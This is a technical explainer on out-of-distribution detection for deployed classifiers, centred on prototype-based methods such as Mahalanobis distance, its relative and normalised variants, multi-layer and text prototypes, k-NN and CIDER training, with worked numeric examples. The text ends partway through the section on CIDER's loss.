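# Prototype-based out-of-distribution detection as a safety check for deployed classifiers

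## Inputs a classifier was not trained for

An image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Engineers choose the list, collect labelled examples of each class, and adjust the weights of a neural network until its outputs mostly match the labels. Once in use, the network also receives pictures that fit none of the classes, and it assigns those to a class too. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to identify such inputs so that a person or a fallback system can handle them. Prototype-based detectors, one family of OOD methods, store one or more representatives (prototypes) of each known class and flag an input when the network's internal representation of it is too far from all of them.

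Take a network that has learned only to tell cats from dogs, and give it a photograph of an airplane. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use this case to show why the problem has no simple fix. The network computes one number, a logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(dog) = exp(z_dog) / [exp(z_cat) + exp(z_dog)]

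The probabilities of cat and dog add up to 1, so the classifier can't assign any probability to "neither". These probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits. If the airplane picture produces a logit of 1 for cat and 4 for dog, the probability of dog is 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or about 95%. Logits of −9 and −6 give the same probability, although they seem to show much weaker support for either animal. A few features in the airplane picture that happened to separate dogs from cats in the training photographs are enough to produce a confident answer.

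Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute high confidence on unfamiliar inputs to the exponential function used to compute class probabilities. It grows so fast that small additions to the logits change the probabilities substantially, so a classifier rarely spreads probability evenly across the classes, even for meaningless inputs. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence in the chosen digit was 91%.

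### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the classifier's training data, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. The distribution is the joint probability P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y, meaning how often each picture appears with each correct label. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways in which it can change. Under semantic shift, the classes change. If a classifier has no airplane class, for example, any label it gives a picture of an airplane is wrong. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different. For example, "cat" is still the right label for a cat in an infrared photograph.

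Researchers agree more on examples of semantic shift than on its formal definition. Yang and colleagues define it as a change in P(Y), the distribution of labels, and note that this also changes P(X), the distribution of inputs. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, hold P(X) fixed and let the probability of a label given the input change. Their definition fits the airplane example poorly, because the appearance of airplane pictures changes P(X).

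Most research on OOD detection concerns semantic shift, so most benchmarks use inputs from classes absent from training. Research has this focus because people usually want a classifier to keep working with a new camera or a different style of picture, without raising an alarm at every such change. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical image classification, where a cautious designer may want answers only for inputs that closely match the training data.

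A safety engineer also has to choose which distribution to measure against. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish what a model has learned from the system's operational design domain, the conditions under which its designers claim it is safe. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain of a car built for the European market. The model may also never have learned a rare European sign that is within the domain but has few training images, though adding more images could correct this.

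Some unfamiliar inputs are also closer to the training classes than others. For the cat-dog classifier, a fox is near-OOD because it shares fur, ears and a general outline with the known classes, while an airplane is far-OOD. There is no sharp line between the two. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on 56 differently trained versions of one image network and sorted the OOD test images into near, far, extreme and synthetic groups. Handwritten digits counted as extreme because the network was trained on photographs. The choice of group accounted for 34% of the variation in results, more than either the detector or the training method by itself, so good results on far-OOD inputs are weak evidence that a detector will catch near-OOD ones.

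Several related tasks share methods with OOD detection, and their names are often confused. Anomaly detection looks for departures from normal data and doesn't need to tell the normal classes apart; Yang and colleagues give the example of a detector for anything that is not a hot dog. Outlier detection finds the unusual members of a complete dataset, for instance to clean the data before training. Open-set recognition requires a classifier to label inputs of known classes correctly and reject everything else. For classifiers this is the same problem as OOD detection, though the two research communities developed separately and build their tests differently. When Wang and colleagues tried methods from each community on the other's tests, methods that did well on one community's tests tended to do well on the other's.

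The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines misclassification detection as looking for errors on in-distribution data. For example, a dog that a classifier trained on cats and dogs labels "cat" is misclassified but is not OOD.

### Scores, thresholds and how researchers grade them

A neural network processes an image in layers. The final layer converts a long vector of numbers, called the image's embedding, into logits. Images with similar features have similar embeddings. An embedding is a point in a high-dimensional space, and training groups the embeddings of cat images in one region and those of dog images in another. A prototype is a point in the same space that represents a class or part of a class.

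A detector gives each input a score S(x), where a high score usually means the input is familiar. The score can come from the classifier's output, such as the largest softmax probability, or from the embedding. Prototype methods typically use the negative distance to the nearest prototype, so that close inputs score high. Engineers choose a threshold λ, and the detector accepts the input as ID if S(x) ≥ λ and flags it as OOD otherwise. In the standard setting, they must choose λ using only ID data because they have no sample of the OOD inputs that the classifier will later receive. Many detectors are post-hoc methods, which add a score to a trained network without retraining it.

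The example below uses ten inputs with invented scores to show how the grading works. Each score represents the largest softmax probability from the cat-dog classifier. The airplane's score is still the 95% given above.

| Input | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | ID | 0.99 |
| Cat | ID | 0.98 |
| Cat | ID | 0.97 |
| Airplane | OOD | 0.95 |
| Dog | ID | 0.91 |
| Fox | OOD | 0.84 |
| Rabbit | OOD | 0.78 |
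| Blurred cat | ID | 0.72 |
| Teapot | OOD | 0.66 |
| Brick wall | OOD | 0.55 |

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. Five inputs of each kind make 25 pairs. The top three animals each score higher than all five OOD inputs (15 pairs), the dog at 0.91 scores higher than four, and the blurred cat scores higher than two. The ID input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%. Random scores would give 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable, that rates an AUROC of 80% to 90% as "good".

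AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but doesn't help anyone choose a threshold. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, and lower is better. With only five ID inputs, accepting 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold has to drop to 0.72 to include the blurred cat. At that threshold, the detector also accepts the airplane, the fox and the rabbit, which are three of the five OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 60%. If the engineer sets the threshold at 0.91 instead, the airplane is the only OOD input accepted, but the detector wrongly flags the blurred cat, one of the five ID inputs.

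So a detector with a "good" AUROC can still let most unfamiliar inputs through at the usual threshold. The invented figure of 60% is plausible. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the average FPR95 for logit-based scores was above 60%. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common OOD inputs are, and that proportion is unknown in deployment.

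The term "false positive rate" (FPR) is easy to misread. In this convention, ID is the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts. To a doctor, a false positive is nearly the opposite, a test that signals a disease the patient doesn't have. It is clearer to call an accepted OOD input a "miss" and a flagged ID input a "false alarm".

Hendrycks and Gimpel reported results with each class as the positive class and pointed out that AUROC stays the same when the classes swap roles, because reversing the sign of every score also reverses every comparison. FPR95 can change. With OOD as the positive class, the threshold in the example would have to catch all five OOD pictures, including the airplane at 0.95. It would then also flag the dog at 0.91 and the blurred cat, so FPR95 would be 40% instead of 60%. FPR95 values from different papers are comparable only if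 the papers use the same convention.

### Unfamiliar inputs and safety

Unfamiliar inputs are common in medicine. The review *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* describes rare diseases, atypical presentations and changes in how hospitals acquire images as routine in clinical work. Difficult cases are also hard to identify reliably. *Critical evaluation of deep neural networks for wrist fracture detection* reports an attempt to use disagreement among nine networks to separate challenging wrist images from the general run of cases, with an AUROC of 62%.

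The way a system handles an object it cannot classify can have fatal consequences. In March 2018, an Uber test car in autonomous mode struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the timeline from the car's data. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, then produced the label "other". Over the next few seconds the label alternated between "vehicle" and "other", then changed to "bicycle", back to "other" and to "bicycle" again. The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path correctly. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

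Uber's software had a category for unknown objects, so the failure was not simply that the classifier had no way to express "none of these". But the software treated anything in that category as stationary and ignored it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. Other failures contributed. The operator looked down toward the centre console for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The software also held back braking for one second after it registered the emergency, a delay Uber's developers had added because they feared false alarms. Anyone who sets a detector's threshold must also weigh false alarms against missed detections.

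### The softmax baseline of 2016

According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the term "out-of-distribution detection" comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper, although work on classifiers that can abstain is older. Their method scores each input by its largest softmax probability and flags the input if the score falls below a threshold.

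A digit classifier gave random noise 91% confidence, but it usually gave real digits more, so ranking inputs by confidence was informative even though the percentage was misleading. The AUROC for digits against noise was 90%. An image network with ten classes reached 95% against photographs of scenes. The method did much worse when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the training data. A part-of-speech tagger trained on *Wall Street Journal* text had an AUROC of 80% against tweets and only 61% against weblogs, whose style is closer to newspaper prose.

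Li and colleagues regard the baseline as still highly competitive, but Krumpl and colleagues compared 21 detectors directly and found that it ranked low on average. Their comparison was broad, though its main results concern a single network design.

The softmax score also has a limit that no choice of threshold can remove. It uses only the logits, and two images with quite different embeddings can have the same logits. Distance-based detectors therefore use the embedding. *SABRE* (2026) describes an early example in its review of the field, the Mahalanobis detector from 2018. This detector scores an input by its distance to the nearest class mean, scaled by how widely the training embeddings vary in each direction.

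### The argument for trusting a nearby prototype

Suppose the cat-dog classifier gets a detector of this kind. The airplane's embedding lies far from both prototypes, and the alarm goes off. A dog lands close to the dog prototype and passes. It is tempting to treat the silence of the alarm as a reason to believe the label, and the case for doing so has four premises:

1. The network's embedding places unfamiliar inputs away from the known classes.
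2. The prototypes represent those classes faithfully.
3. A threshold that engineers set on known data keeps a usable error rate in use.
4. The flagged inputs are the ones whose predictions do not deserve trust.

Therefore a prediction near a prototype deserves trust.

Li and colleagues reject the first premise outright. They argue that training a network to tell cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn features that set airplanes apart, so an airplane's embedding may well fall among those of dogs. The second premise can fail even when the embedding is good. If the training dogs form two clusters, perhaps lapdogs and wolfhounds, their average embedding may fall in the empty space between the clusters.

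The third premise is that a detector's benchmark performance will hold in deployment. *SABRE* identifies this as a recurring assumption, but there is already some evidence against it. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that detectors with strong results on varied photographs do worse when the training data come from one narrow domain, such as medical imaging or industrial inspection.

The fourth premise is about inputs the detector flags, but the conclusion is about inputs it doesn't flag, so the argument works only if the detector flags nearly all the untrustworthy inputs. Krumpl and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that it does. One of their better detectors separated in-distribution from out-of-distribution images with an AUROC of about 90%, but its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions was 50%, which is chance.

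## Class prototypes computed from a trained network

An engineer can build the simplest prototype detector from a trained network and its labelled training images in four steps.

1. Run every training image through the network and record its embedding.
2. Average the embeddings of each class. This average is the class's prototype.
3. Compute the embedding of a new image and measure its distance to every prototype.
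4. Take the smallest distance, with its sign reversed, as the score, and flag the image if the score falls below the threshold.

If z is the embedding of an input x, N_c the number of training images in class c and d the chosen distance, then the prototype and the score are

μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ z_i, summed over the training images of class c

S(x) = −min_c d(z, μ_c)

This post-hoc method requires one pass over the training data to compute the prototypes. The label still comes from the network's final layer, so the nearest prototype may belong to a different class from the one the network predicts. For example, an image that the network labels "cat" can pass the check because it lies close to the dog prototype.

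### Origins in classification

Nearest-class-mean classification, which assigns an input to the class with the closest average, is much older than OOD detection for neural networks. Snell and colleagues (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, applied it to embeddings in order to recognise classes from a handful of examples, too few to train a final layer in the usual way. *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* (2018) describes the training, in which each round computes one average per class from a small labelled set, classifies other images by their distance to those averages, and adjusts the network to make the correct classes more probable. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, adapt this framework to detection. Their method first scales every embedding to length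 one, then averages the embeddings in each class.

A prototypical network learns an embedding in which class averages work well. Snell and colleagues used squared Euclidean distance for theirs. They also tried learning how widely each class varies in each dimension, but this brought no improvement, and they suggest that the network was flexible enough without the extra parameters. A post-hoc detector uses an embedding that the classifier's training has already fixed, so engineers have to choose a distance that suits it.

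### Euclidean, cosine and Mahalanobis distance

Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance:

d(z, μ_c) = √[Σ_j (z_j − μ_cj)²], summed over the dimensions j

Euclidean distance treats a one-unit difference the same in every direction and for every class, so it suits classes that form round clouds of the same size (spherical Gaussians).

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors, both measured from the origin:

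cos(z, μ_c) = z·μ_c / (‖z‖ ‖μ_c‖)

Here ‖z‖ is the length of z. The cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A detector can use 1 − cos as the distance. This assumes that an embedding's direction carries the information about its class and that its length can be ignored.

Mahalanobis distance takes account of how widely the training embeddings vary. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use its square:

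d²(z, μ_c) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The covariance matrix Σ records how far embeddings typically fall from their own class mean in each dimension and how deviations in different dimensions correlate. Lee and colleagues estimate one matrix from all classes combined, so they assume every class forms a Gaussian cloud with the same shape and orientation.

A two-dimensional example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose the class means are (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the shared variances are 4 horizontally and 0.25 vertically, with no correlation between the two. Embeddings of both classes then spread widely from left to right and hardly at all up and down. Two new inputs arrive, at (2, 2) and (−3, 0). The Euclidean distance to the nearest mean is √(2² + 2²) = 2.83 for the input at (2, 2) and 3 for the input at (−3, 0), so (−3, 0) looks less familiar. Mahalanobis distance divides each squared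 difference by the variance in that direction:

(2, 2): √(2²/4 + 2²/0.25) = √17 = 4.12

(−3, 0): √(3²/4 + 0²/0.25) = √2.25 = 1.5

The point (2, 2) now looks much less familiar, because it differs from the classes in a direction in which they barely vary. A Euclidean threshold of 2.9 flags only (−3, 0), and a Mahalanobis threshold of 3 flags only (2, 2). Cosine similarity can't be used with the first class, because its prototype is at the origin and so has no direction.

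### The Gaussian assumption behind the score

Lee and colleagues justify Mahalanobis distance through a link with softmax. Suppose the classes really are Gaussian clouds with one shared covariance. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of finding an embedding z in class c is then

−½ (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) = μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ z − ½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c − ½ zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z

The first two terms on the right form an ordinary logit, with weights Σ⁻¹μ_c and a bias that doesn't depend on the input. The last term lowers the log-probability of every class by the same amount, so it cancels in the softmax. A Gaussian model of this kind therefore produces exactly the probabilities of a softmax classifier. The Mahalanobis score keeps the last term, which is why it can detect inputs that softmax misses.

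The argument doesn't work in reverse, since a softmax classifier can perform well without Gaussian embeddings. Lee and colleagues say only that the embeddings "might" be Gaussian. As a check, they classified images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance and matched the softmax layer's accuracy on three datasets. This is good evidence that the means are well placed, but weaker evidence about the shape of each class's distribution far from its mean, where a detector has to work.

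The plain Mahalanobis score gave a moderate improvement over the softmax baseline in their experiments. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used pictures of house numbers as OOD inputs. The FPR95 was 68% for the softmax baseline, 45% for the plain Mahalanobis score, and 13% for ODIN, an improved softmax detector. Two additions lowered the Mahalanobis figure to 4%. The first slightly changes the pixels of each input in the direction that raises its score, which separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs more clearly. The second computes a score at every layer of the network and adds the scores with learned weights.

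These additions need tuning. *Why Should we Combine Training and Post-Training Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2019) objects that this tuning requires samples of the OOD test data. Lee and colleagues report that tuning on ID data alone preserves the method's performance. The 4% figure is for a more elaborate detector than the one most people now call "Mahalanobis". Later work moved to the embedding just before the final layer, as Müller and Hein (2025) note in their review of these methods in *Mahalanobis++*.

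### Estimating the covariance

A covariance matrix takes far more data to estimate than an average, because for embeddings of 2,048 numbers it has about 2.1 million distinct entries. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, simulated the effect of limited data by drawing training and test points from the same Gaussian distribution. With 2,000 dimensions and 5,000 training points, the test points lay clearly farther from the fitted model than the training points did. Points from a moderately shifted distribution were hard to tell apart from those test points.

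In another of their simulations, two classes shared one covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 training points per class. At 2,000 dimensions, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell to about 50%, while a detector that compares each point with its local neighbourhood stayed above 80%. With 10,000 training points per class, the Mahalanobis detector performed almost as well as the local one. These data are artificial, with no correlation between dimensions, and real embeddings are more structured. The results still give engineers a reason to set the threshold on images left out of the covariance estimate. Training images lie closer to a model fitted to them than new images do, so a threshold chosen on training images would cause too many false alarms.

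Pooling all classes into one covariance matrix makes the estimate more stable. Keeping only the variance of each dimension and ignoring correlations takes less computation, and Euclidean distance needs no covariance estimate. When Maciejewski and colleagues compared these versions on real image networks, none was best in every case, and on some benchmarks the simple distances did better than Mahalanobis.

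The pooled matrix can also lack an inverse, because the training embeddings do not vary in some directions. *Igeood* (2022) describes this as common and says that implementations use a pseudo-inverse instead, which gives those directions zero weight. If an input differs from the training data only in such a direction, the difference adds nothing to its distance, even though no training image varied that way.

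### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations over all directions, and most of those directions may be uninformative. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) examined a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with CIFAR-10 as the near-OOD test. The OOD images deviated more than ID images in the 120 directions with the largest variance, but by about the same amount in the rest. There were so many of these remaining directions that their sum obscured this difference, and the AUROC was only 75%.

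Their correction subtracts a background distance:

RMD_c(z) = MD_c(z) − MD_0(z)

S(x) = −min_c RMD_c(z)

MD_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c. MD_0 is the squared distance to the mean of the whole training set, using the covariance of all embeddings regardless of class. In a direction where the classes don't differ, the two distances are nearly equal, so the subtraction cancels them. The result is a likelihood ratio that measures how much better the embedding fits one class than the training data as a whole.

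The earlier example shows both the benefit and the drawback. If the two classes are equally large, the overall mean is (2, 0), the overall horizontal variance is 8 and the vertical variance is still 0.25. The table adds a third input at (0, 10), far above the first class. In every column, a higher value means the input is less familiar. The relative distance can be negative because it is a difference of squares.

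| Embedding | Euclidean | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), a class mean | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| (−3, 0) | 3 | 1.5 | −0.88 |
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 4.12 | 1.00 |
| (0, 10) | 10 | 20 | −0.50 |

The input at (0, 10) has by far the largest Mahalanobis distance, but its relative distance equals that of the class mean. Both classes have the same vertical mean and variance, so the subtraction cancels the input's entire vertical deviation. Relative Mahalanobis distance therefore relies on unfamiliar inputs differing from the known classes in the same directions in which those classes differ from each other, which cannot be verified before those inputs are seen.

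The assumption often held on near-OOD benchmarks. Subtracting the background raised the AUROC from 75% to 81% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, though the softmax baseline already reached 80%. On genomic sequences, the AUROC rose from 53% to 69%. The largest gain, from 75% to 92%, was in detecting requests outside a virtual assistant's range, using a language model that had not yet been trained on the task.

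Training the network further on the known classes removed most of these gains. Both scores then reached about 98% on the virtual assistant's requests. With an image network trained further in the same way, the plain distance did slightly better on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10, reaching 94% compared with 93% for the other score. Ren and colleagues conjecture that this further training removes the uninformative directions from the embedding.

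The genomics network was an exception, because its plain Mahalanobis score got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs even as its classification improved. Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, test accuracy rose from 82% to 86% while the score's AUROC fell from 66% to 53%.

### Embedding length and normalisation

Müller and Hein found a more basic problem in the Gaussian model. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, almost all points lie at a distance of about √(tr Σ + ‖μ_c‖²) from the origin, where tr Σ is the sum of the variances. If the model were right, the embeddings of a class would have almost equal lengths. Müller and Hein measured the lengths in SwinV2-B, an image network trained on ImageNet, and found that they varied far more, both within and between classes.

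Variation in embedding length distorts the score. In this network, images with long embeddings tended to have large Mahalanobis distances and those with short embeddings small ones, whether or not the images were familiar. Unfamiliar images with short embeddings therefore passed the check. When Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the embeddings of OOD images, the detector caught more of them, and when they shortened the embeddings, it caught fewer. This also explains why Mahalanobis detectors sometimes accept plain black or single-colour images. Such images contain little variation, often activate the network weakly and so produce short embeddings.

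Their solution, Mahalanobis++, divides each embedding by its own length:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖

The engineer computes the class means and covariance from these normalised embeddings and normalises each new input's embedding too. This leaves only direction, as with cosine similarity, but the Mahalanobis formula still adjusts for how widely directions vary. On NINCO, a set of OOD photographs checked to contain none of the ImageNet classes, normalisation cut SwinV2-B's FPR95 from 58% to 31%. It also reduced the network's failures on 17 tests with simple synthetic images from 10 to zero.

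Normalisation lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% across 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets. The largest drop was for a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method, which pulls images of the same class together. The plain Mahalanobis score missed 95.5% of OOD inputs for this network, and the normalised score missed 44.5%. Normalisation did not help three of the 44 networks. Two of these were vision transformers whose embedding lengths were already regular, and it raised their FPR95 by nearly three points.

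Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found a smaller benefit on 12 transformer networks. The average fell only from 37.2% to 36.0%, and the figure for one vision transformer rose from 35.7% to 38.7%. They propose an adjustable version, z / ‖z‖^β, where a β of 0 leaves the embedding unchanged and a β of 1 normalises it fully. With β at 0.5, an embedding of length 4 shrinks to length 2.

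They choose β from ID data with a rule that combines the number of directions in which neighbouring embeddings vary and the rate at which the variance within classes falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. This brought the average down to 35.3%, less than one point better than full normalisation. The rule is partly empirical, since it picks the peak of the combined quantity for some networks and the lowest point for others. The best β also varied with the OOD dataset, so no rule that uses only ID data can find it every time.

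Normalisation makes Euclidean and cosine distance almost interchangeable. The squared Euclidean distance between two vectors of length one is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so both distances rank inputs identically. They can differ slightly when the prototype is not scaled to length one. A prototype is the average of a class's unit vectors, and the more those vectors spread out, the shorter it becomes. Zohrabi and colleagues leave the average as it is in their first stage, so the spread of a class affects its distances. Other methods scale the average back to length one, which removes that effect.

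### Prototypes from several layers

Early layers of an image network respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures, while late layers respond to features that separate the classes. An unfamiliar input may look ordinary in the last layer and odd in an earlier one. Lee and colleagues combined layers in 2018, using weights that needed tuning. *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) also combines layers, using cosine similarity and equal weights.

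At each chosen layer, a convolutional network produces a grid of values for every feature it computes. The method averages each grid to a single number, collects these numbers into a vector and scales the vector to length one. It then averages the vectors of each class and scales the result to length one again, so that every class has a separate prototype p at every layer. A new image receives the score

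s(x) = (1/L) Σ_ℓ max_c cos(z_ℓ, p_ℓc), summed over the L layers

The method takes the maximum over classes separately at each layer. An image can therefore score well by matching the cat prototype at one layer and the dog prototype at the next, even if it matches no single class at every layer.

Gul and colleagues use the last three blocks of the network, which gave better results than the final block alone on all three of their in-distribution datasets. They need only part of the training data to compute the prototypes. The method already performed well with 5% to 10% of the data, and the benefit of adding more levelled off at about 25%.

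The method did best on inputs that look very different from the training images. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 had an AUROC of 96% against house numbers, compared with 73% for the softmax baseline. Against CIFAR-10, which contains similar photographs, the network had 74% and the baseline 76%. Gul and colleagues ran four such near-OOD comparisons, using two networks and training on each CIFAR set in turn, and the softmax baseline had the higher AUROC in three of them. Earlier layers helped with house numbers but not with CIFAR-10, probably because texture and colour differ plainly between photographs of animals and house numbers, but hardly at all between two sets of similar photographs.

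On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Prototype Fusion had an average AUROC of 87% and an FPR95 of 43%, compared with 84% and 51% for a Mahalanobis detector. LaREx, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off, had a higher AUROC of 89% but a slightly worse FPR95 of 46%. On RegNet, another image network, Prototype Fusion did worse on both measures than ReAct, which limits unusually large activations before computing a score from the logits. The paper's abstract reports improvements of 4.41 points in AUROC and 13.58 points in FPR95 from the RegNet experiment, but these are improvements over NNGuide, a weaker method than ReAct. The paper also doesn't compare Prototype Fusion with the nearest-neighbour score or Mahalanobis++, so its results don't show whether using several layers is better than using one well-normalised layer.

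### Prototypes made from class names

A prototype can also come from text. Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from captioned images to place an image and its matching text close together in one embedding space. An engineer can therefore use the model's embedding of a phrase like "a photo of a dog" as the dog prototype. The engineer needs no training images of dogs and can add a class by writing another phrase.

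Maximum concept matching, a method from 2022, compares an image with these text prototypes by cosine similarity and passes the similarities s_c through a softmax:

S(x) = max_c exp(s_c/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly differences between the similarities affect the score. An image scores high if it matches one name much better than the others, and low if it matches all names about equally. The softmax again makes the comparison relative, so with two classes, an image with similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 gets the same score as one with 0.20 and 0.10, although the second matches both names less well. In 2025 Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues extended the method to intermediate layers, which they select by an entropy rule. According to Gul and colleagues, the extension works less well for models whose layers contain much the same information.

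Text prototypes also change what "in-distribution" means. Averaging training images gives a prototype of the dogs that the classifier learned from, whereas the phrase "a photo of a dog" gives a prototype of whatever the vision-language model associates with those words. A text-based detector may therefore accept drawings or breeds that were absent from the classifier's training data. Text prototypes also need informative class names, so a factory that sorts defects by code number would first have to describe them in words.

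### Storing individual examples

The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) score does without prototypes. It keeps the embedding of every training image, usually normalised, and scores a new input by its distance to the k-th closest one:

S(x) = −‖ẑ − ẑ_(k)‖

With k = 50, an input passes only if at least 50 training embeddings lie within the threshold distance, so a single mislabelled or odd training image can't make an unfamiliar input pass. The method makes no assumption about the shape of a class. For example, if a dog class has separate clusters for lapdogs and wolfhounds, an input between the clusters is rejected because it is far from every stored example, even if it is close to the class average.

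This flexibility requires more memory and time. The table compares the methods for a classifier with 1,000 classes, one million training images and embeddings of 1,024 numbers, roughly the scale of ImageNet. Each number takes up four bytes, and each search covers all the stored vectors.

| | Class means | Means and shared covariance | k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers stored | 1.0 million | 2.1 million | 1.0 billion |
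| Memory | 4 MB | 8 MB | 4 GB |
| Multiplications per input | 1.0 million | 2.1 million | 1.0 billion |

Engineers can reduce the memory or computation k-NN requires by storing only a sample of the training images or by using an approximate search. Its memory use still grows with the number of stored images, while that of prototypes grows only with the number of classes.

k-NN's extra storage did not improve detection on ImageNet. Over Müller and Hein's 44 networks, k-NN had an average FPR95 of 48.9%, worse than the plain Mahalanobis score at 42.5% and much worse than the normalised one at 34.9%. Janiak and colleagues also found k-NN worse than plain Mahalanobis on their 12 networks, at 40.1% compared with 37.2%. k-NN probably does worse because it measures ordinary distance between normalised embeddings, which gives no extra weight to deviations in directions where the classes barely vary.

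But k-NN works better than the plain Mahalanobis score when the Gaussian model fits badly. On the contrastively trained ResNet-50, k-NN missed 47% of OOD inputs, while the Mahalanobis score missed 95.5%. k-NN also needs no covariance matrix, so it is worth testing when a classifier has long embeddings and few training images.

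## Training a network around its class prototypes

Engineers usually train a classifier by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. This loss does not directly control how tightly each class clusters or how far apart the clusters lie. Instead of adding a post-hoc detector, an engineer who can retrain the network can include the prototypes in the loss to shape the embedding for distance-based detection. *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced CIDER, a method that does this. One part of its loss pulls the embedding of each image toward its class prototype, and the other pushes the prototypes of different classes apart.

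### Embeddings on a sphere

CIDER's network computes an ordinary embedding, which a small extra network, the projection head, reduces to 128 numbers. The method then divides the resulting vector by its length. Every embedding z therefore has length one and lies on a hypersphere (a sphere in more than three dimensions). Because CIDER normalises embeddings throughout training, rather than afterwards as Müller and Hein did, the network has to learn to represent the class by direction alone.

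CIDER models each class on this sphere with a von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution:

p(z | c) = Z(κ) exp(κ μ_c·z)

The prototype μ_c is the mean direction of class c and also has length one. The larger the concentration κ, the more tightly the embeddings gather around μ_c. At κ = 0, they spread evenly over the sphere. Z(κ) only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The dot product μ_c·z is the cosine of the angle between the embedding and the prototype, so the density falls off equally in every direction around μ_c. This makes the vMF distribution the equivalent of a round Gaussian on the sphere. *von Mises-Fisher Loss* (2021) notes that it has maximum entropy, so using it assumes nothing about a class beyond its mean direction and concentration. Like a round Gaussian, it cannot describe a class that varies much more in one direction than in another.

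CIDER uses the same κ for every class. Z(κ) then cancels, and the probability that an embedding belongs to class c is

P(c | z) = exp(μ_c·z / τ) / Σ_j exp(μ_j·z / τ), with τ = 1/κ

This is a softmax with cosine similarities in place of logits.

### The compactness loss

The first part of CIDER's loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct class over the N training embeddings, where c(i) is the class of embedding i:

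L_comp = −(1/N) Σ_i log P(c(i) | z_i)

Suppose the cat prototype is (1, 0), the dog prototype is (0, 1), and a cat picture has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Its cosine similarity is 0.8 to cat and 0.6 to dog. With τ at 0.1, the value Ming and colleagues used, the probability of cat is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If training rotates the embedding to (0.96, 0.28), the probability rises to 99.9% and the loss falls to 0.001, although the embedding is still 16 degrees from the cat prototype.

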